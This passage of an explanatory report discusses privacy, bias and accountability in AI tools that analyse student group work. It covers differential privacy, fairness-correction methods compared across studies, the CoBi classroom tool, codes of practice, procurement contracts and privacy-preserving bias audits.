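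Averages for small groups are already less reliable because of chance, and adding noise to protect privacy widens the gap. Chance error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the group's size, while the error from added noise shrinks in proportion to the size itself. An average over four students therefore has about 2.5 times the chance error of an average over 26, but 6.5 times the error from noise. Watson (2026) argues more generally in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* that privacy, accuracy and fairness limit one another, and that minority groups bear part of the burden.

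Repeated charts need still more noise. If ten weekly charts share a total privacy budget of 1, each gets 0.1, which raises the typical noise for the 26 classmates to 38 points. In group work, one student's remarks can also change the scores of three teammates, so hiding that student's influence could take up to four times as much noise.

Liu and colleagues advise against differential privacy for small datasets, precise analysis or rapid responses, and a live chart of one class involves all three. A chart that shows a student their own score has to reveal that student's data, so differential privacy suits district statistics and model training better than feedback.

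Liu and colleagues tested differential privacy on records of adult students at the Open University in Britain, using a model that predicted who would pass a course. They added noise to the input data, during training, or to the predictions, with the privacy parameter ε ranging from 0.01 to 10,000. Noise in the input data reduced accuracy the least. This contradicts earlier research, and they suspect that the dataset is unusual. They also simulated an attacker trying to identify whose records the model was trained on.

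The attacker nearly always failed. At worst, the share of people correctly identified as being in the training data exceeded the share wrongly identified by about 0.02. But the attacker did no better at ε = 10,000, where there is practically no noise, so this simple model seems to have leaked little to begin with. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of the noise's drawbacks than of the protection it provides.

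### Closing the gaps that an audit finds

The best-known test of bias fixes in education concerns college graduation, not group work. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 to train models that predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. Among students who did earn one in that time, a typical model wrongly predicted that 21 per cent of Hispanic students, 19 per cent of Black students, 12 per cent of White students and 6 per cent of Asian students would not.

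They then tried four common remedies. Two change the data before training:

- **Reweighting** makes some students count for more. If 70 per cent of all students graduate but only 56 per cent of Black students do, each Black graduate gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.56 = 1.25, and each Black non-graduate 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68.
- **Disparate impact removal** adjusts other information about students, such as family composition, until its distribution looks the same in every racial group and no longer gives away a student's race.

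The other two build fairness into the model. One retrains it repeatedly under a fairness constraint, and the other trains a second model to correct the first.

Reweighting barely helped, and Gándara and colleagues conclude that a shortage of successful minoritized students in the data is not a main cause of the bias. Disparate impact removal helped more, especially for Black students, and the fairness constraint helped most, but no method eliminated the gaps. Most methods lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The corrective second model raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising for a method meant to restrict a model. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

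The most encouraging figure comes from *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, a Brookings Institution summary by Gándara and Anahideh (2025). Building fairness into training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21 per cent to about 2 per cent. A model can do this partly by predicting success for more Hispanic students, including those who won't graduate. The summary gives no matching figure for wrong predictions of success.

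Two newer studies reached different conclusions about some of the same methods. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, predicted whether 25,690 Open University students would pass. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, tried to identify which of 215 high-school students were likely to do badly in an advanced statistics exam.

| Method | Gándara and colleagues: race | Opoku and colleagues: gender, age, disability, deprivation | Cheng and colleagues: race |
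|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Barely helped | Smaller gaps, little accuracy lost | Not tested |
| Copying students from the smaller group | Not tested | Not tested | More accurate, but a larger gap in who was flagged |
| Disparate impact removal | Helped, gaps remained | Smaller gaps, little accuracy lost | Not tested |
| Fairness constraint in training | Helped most, gaps remained | Not tested | Not tested |
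| Adjusting scores or thresholds afterwards | Not tested | Worst method | Smaller gap in who was flagged |
| Leaving out the demographic label | Not tested | Helped with deprivation | Little change |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the different groups and data. Cheng and colleagues' results are also fragile. Only about 25 of their 215 students were neither White nor Asian. The researchers also appear to have duplicated students' data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the same student could be in both, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. A school can't assume that a method in this table will work.

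These methods raise further difficulties in group work. Reweighting needs labelled training examples, so it can't be used with a language model that is only prompted. Separate thresholds are easier to apply. Suppose software credits a remark when it is at least 50 per cent confident that the remark builds on a teammate's idea. Suppose also that it finds 80 per cent of such remarks by native speakers but only 60 per cent by English learners, whose transcripts are less accurate. Lowering the English learners' threshold to 40 per cent might close that gap, but the software would also credit more remarks that don't build on a teammate's idea, because a lower threshold doesn't restore words missing from the transcripts. In the United States, a threshold based on race would also invite a claim of intentional discrimination.

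Tuning the speech recogniser deals with the cause. It lowered error rates in both the tutoring audit by Ezema and colleagues and the online Spanish classes that Kellert and colleagues studied, but it did not make them equal between groups in either case. Tuning also requires a school or vendor to record and transcribe the students whom the software misunderstands, so those who benefit most from the improved accuracy give up the most privacy.

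### Limits on how people use the results

If a score can't be made accurate enough for everyone, a school can limit what the score is used for. CoBi, a classroom tool from the US National AI Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT), has several such limits. *The Community Builder (CoBi)* (Breideband, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool works.

A middle-school class using CoBi first makes agreements about how its members want to treat one another, such as being respectful, being equitable, showing commitment to the community and moving the group's thinking forward. One microphone per table then records the students. Whisper transcribes the talk in ten-second pieces, and three classifiers each estimate the probability that a piece shows one of the agreements. A piece counts as showing an agreement if the probability is above 0.5. CoBi combines the results from all the tables and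 shows them to the whole class as a radar chart or a growing tree.

The display contains no score for a student or a table, so nobody can copy one into a gradebook. Because the data is pooled, one student's badly transcribed remarks affect the class's tree and not that student's mark. However, the teacher can't use the display to see which table is shutting someone out. The 2023 version also greyed out the fourth agreement, being equitable, because the researchers hadn't yet built a classifier for it.

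CoBi shows the class only a tree, which protects privacy less than it appears to. The teacher can reveal the top-ranked remarks, and classmates will often recognise who said them. The system records audio and video and processes them in Amazon's cloud. It also belongs to a larger research toolkit whose modules can separate speakers, recognise the same person again, track eye gaze and detect off-task talk, so researchers could analyse individuals from the same recordings.

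Revealing remarks is also meant to let students notice CoBi's mistakes. In a first test with one teacher and 23 students, the students liked the tool but explained their results by their own behaviour, with comments such as "we need to do better next time", instead of considering that CoBi might be wrong. A later newsletter from the University of Colorado Boulder describes tests of a second version in three curriculum units, but still lists CoBi's effect on learning as an open question.

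The students' reaction shows the risk of relying on a right to correct labels. The right matters, since Ximena and Diego had good objections that no accuracy test would have raised, but they raised them when Santos-Deonizio sat down with them and asked. A student who assumes the software is right won't complain, and one who doubts it may not want to argue with a teacher. A school could make correction easier by showing students their own labels before anyone else sees them, and by starting the conversation with a label the software got wrong. Breideband and colleagues planned to let students type in invented remarks and see how CoBi responds, which would also show students that the software can be wrong, without exposing anyone.

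Banning the use of AI collaboration scores in grading protects students from the most direct consequence of a scoring error. A written ban is hard to enforce because a teacher who has seen a low score may remember it when assigning grades. The ban works better if the software produces no individual scores or can't send them to the gradebook. A school that buys a product with automatic grade syncing would need to have that feature turned off.

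Teacher review is the other common safeguard. Sun and colleagues warn against relying only on a language model to decide when to step in, because its mistakes can make a group that is on track look off track, or let a struggling group go unnoticed. A teacher who visits every flagged group will correct the first kind of mistake but not the second, because the software does not flag the groups it misses. Checking every label takes too long. If 30 students make 40 remarks each in a lesson, and each label takes ten seconds to check, the teacher needs more than three hours. A teacher could instead check a random sample of groups, including some that the software did not flag.

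### Codes of practice, contracts and certificates

Three documents have shaped much of the discussion of learning analytics in European universities. Jisc, the British agency for technology in higher education, published a code of practice in 2015 that covers areas including transparency, consent, access and the validity of the analysis. Under the code, qualified staff should review an institution's algorithms. DELICATE, a 2016 checklist by Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller, has eight points whose initials spell its name: determination, explain, legitimate, involve, consent, anonymise, technical and external. SHEILA, a framework from an EU-funded project, helps universities write their own policies. Its developers interviewed 78 senior managers at 51 institutions in 16 countries, but the interviews are not evidence that the framework changed what universities do.

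There is little evidence that these safeguards work. Liu and colleagues, reviewing privacy solutions in the field, note that framework-based ones tend to be conceptual and that most of these lack empirical validation. An institution can also satisfy a checklist without achieving its purpose. In the Monash course, a reviewer could have ticked "explain" and "consent" even though most of the students interviewed hadn't read the whole explanatory statement. "Anonymise" is also hard to follow when four people share a table and know one another.

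Purchasing rules have more force than a voluntary code, because a school can refuse to buy. American school districts often add standard data-protection agreements to their contracts to limit what a vendor may do with student records. For group-work software, a contract could also require the vendor to announce when it changes the speech recogniser or language model, supply the scores needed for an audit, and disable functions the school doesn't want. A public list of which functions were bought and which were switched on might have prevented much of the dispute at Nanjing University.

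Certification could save each school from repeating the same checks. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, certifies educational products, including for responsible AI design and attention to racial equity. These certificates largely cover how a company works and don't show that its software transcribes a particular school's students equally well. Certifiers also need supervision. The Federal Trade Commission approves private programmes that check whether companies comply with COPPA, the federal law on children's data. One of these programmes, Aristotle, left the approved list in 2021 after the commission's staff raised concerns that it wasn't monitoring its members closely enough.

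### Checking for bias without building a file on every student

Auditing for racial bias requires data on students' race, but good privacy practice is to collect such data only when there is a clear need. When Cheng and colleagues removed race from their models, neither accuracy nor fairness changed much, because other information about students is correlated with race. They note that removing it can even make bias harder to detect.

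Baker and others advise using demographic data to test a model but not to train it. A school could keep the list of students' demographic groups and the vendor could keep the scores, with the same random codes identifying students in both files. An independent auditor would join the files, publish the score gaps between groups and delete the joined file. The school would not disclose any student's race to the vendor or need to enter it in the scoring system.

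The published gaps could still expose students in very small groups, and differential privacy can help with little loss of precision. Suppose an auditor checks one remark from each of 290 students in a group, and the software is right about 80 per cent of them. The margin of error from chance is 4.6 points, and noise at ε = 1 raises it to only 4.7. With 20 students and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the margin rises from 20 points to about 24. Noise that would ruin a class chart is therefore tolerable in an audit with enough students to be informative. An audit of four students would be useless even without noise.

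Asking students to volunteer their demographic details gives them more control, but differences in who refuses would distort the audit, as they do with recordings. Guessing the details with software is worse because it creates sensitive data without asking students, and the guesses can be wrong, as may have happened in the dataset for estimating attention.

Another approach is to build one reusable test set. Students from many backgrounds would be paid, with their parents' permission, to hold recorded discussions, which experts would label. A vendor could test each new version of its software on the same recordings, so ordinary students would not have to supply their race for every audit. The recordings would need strict protection, and an independent body should hold them, because a vendor that had them could tune its software to the test. A school would still need a small check of its own,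 because the recordings wouldn't reproduce the noise and seating of its classrooms.

Synthetic student data may be a cheaper safeguard. In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Vadiee, Khalil and Joksimovic (2025) generated such data and applied fairness methods to it before training. This improved fairness more than applying the same methods to real data, which is promising for models that predict results from tables of student records. For group work, a synthetic discussion would have to reproduce how real students hesitate, switch languages and interrupt one another, and an audit based on it would miss whatever the generator got wrong.
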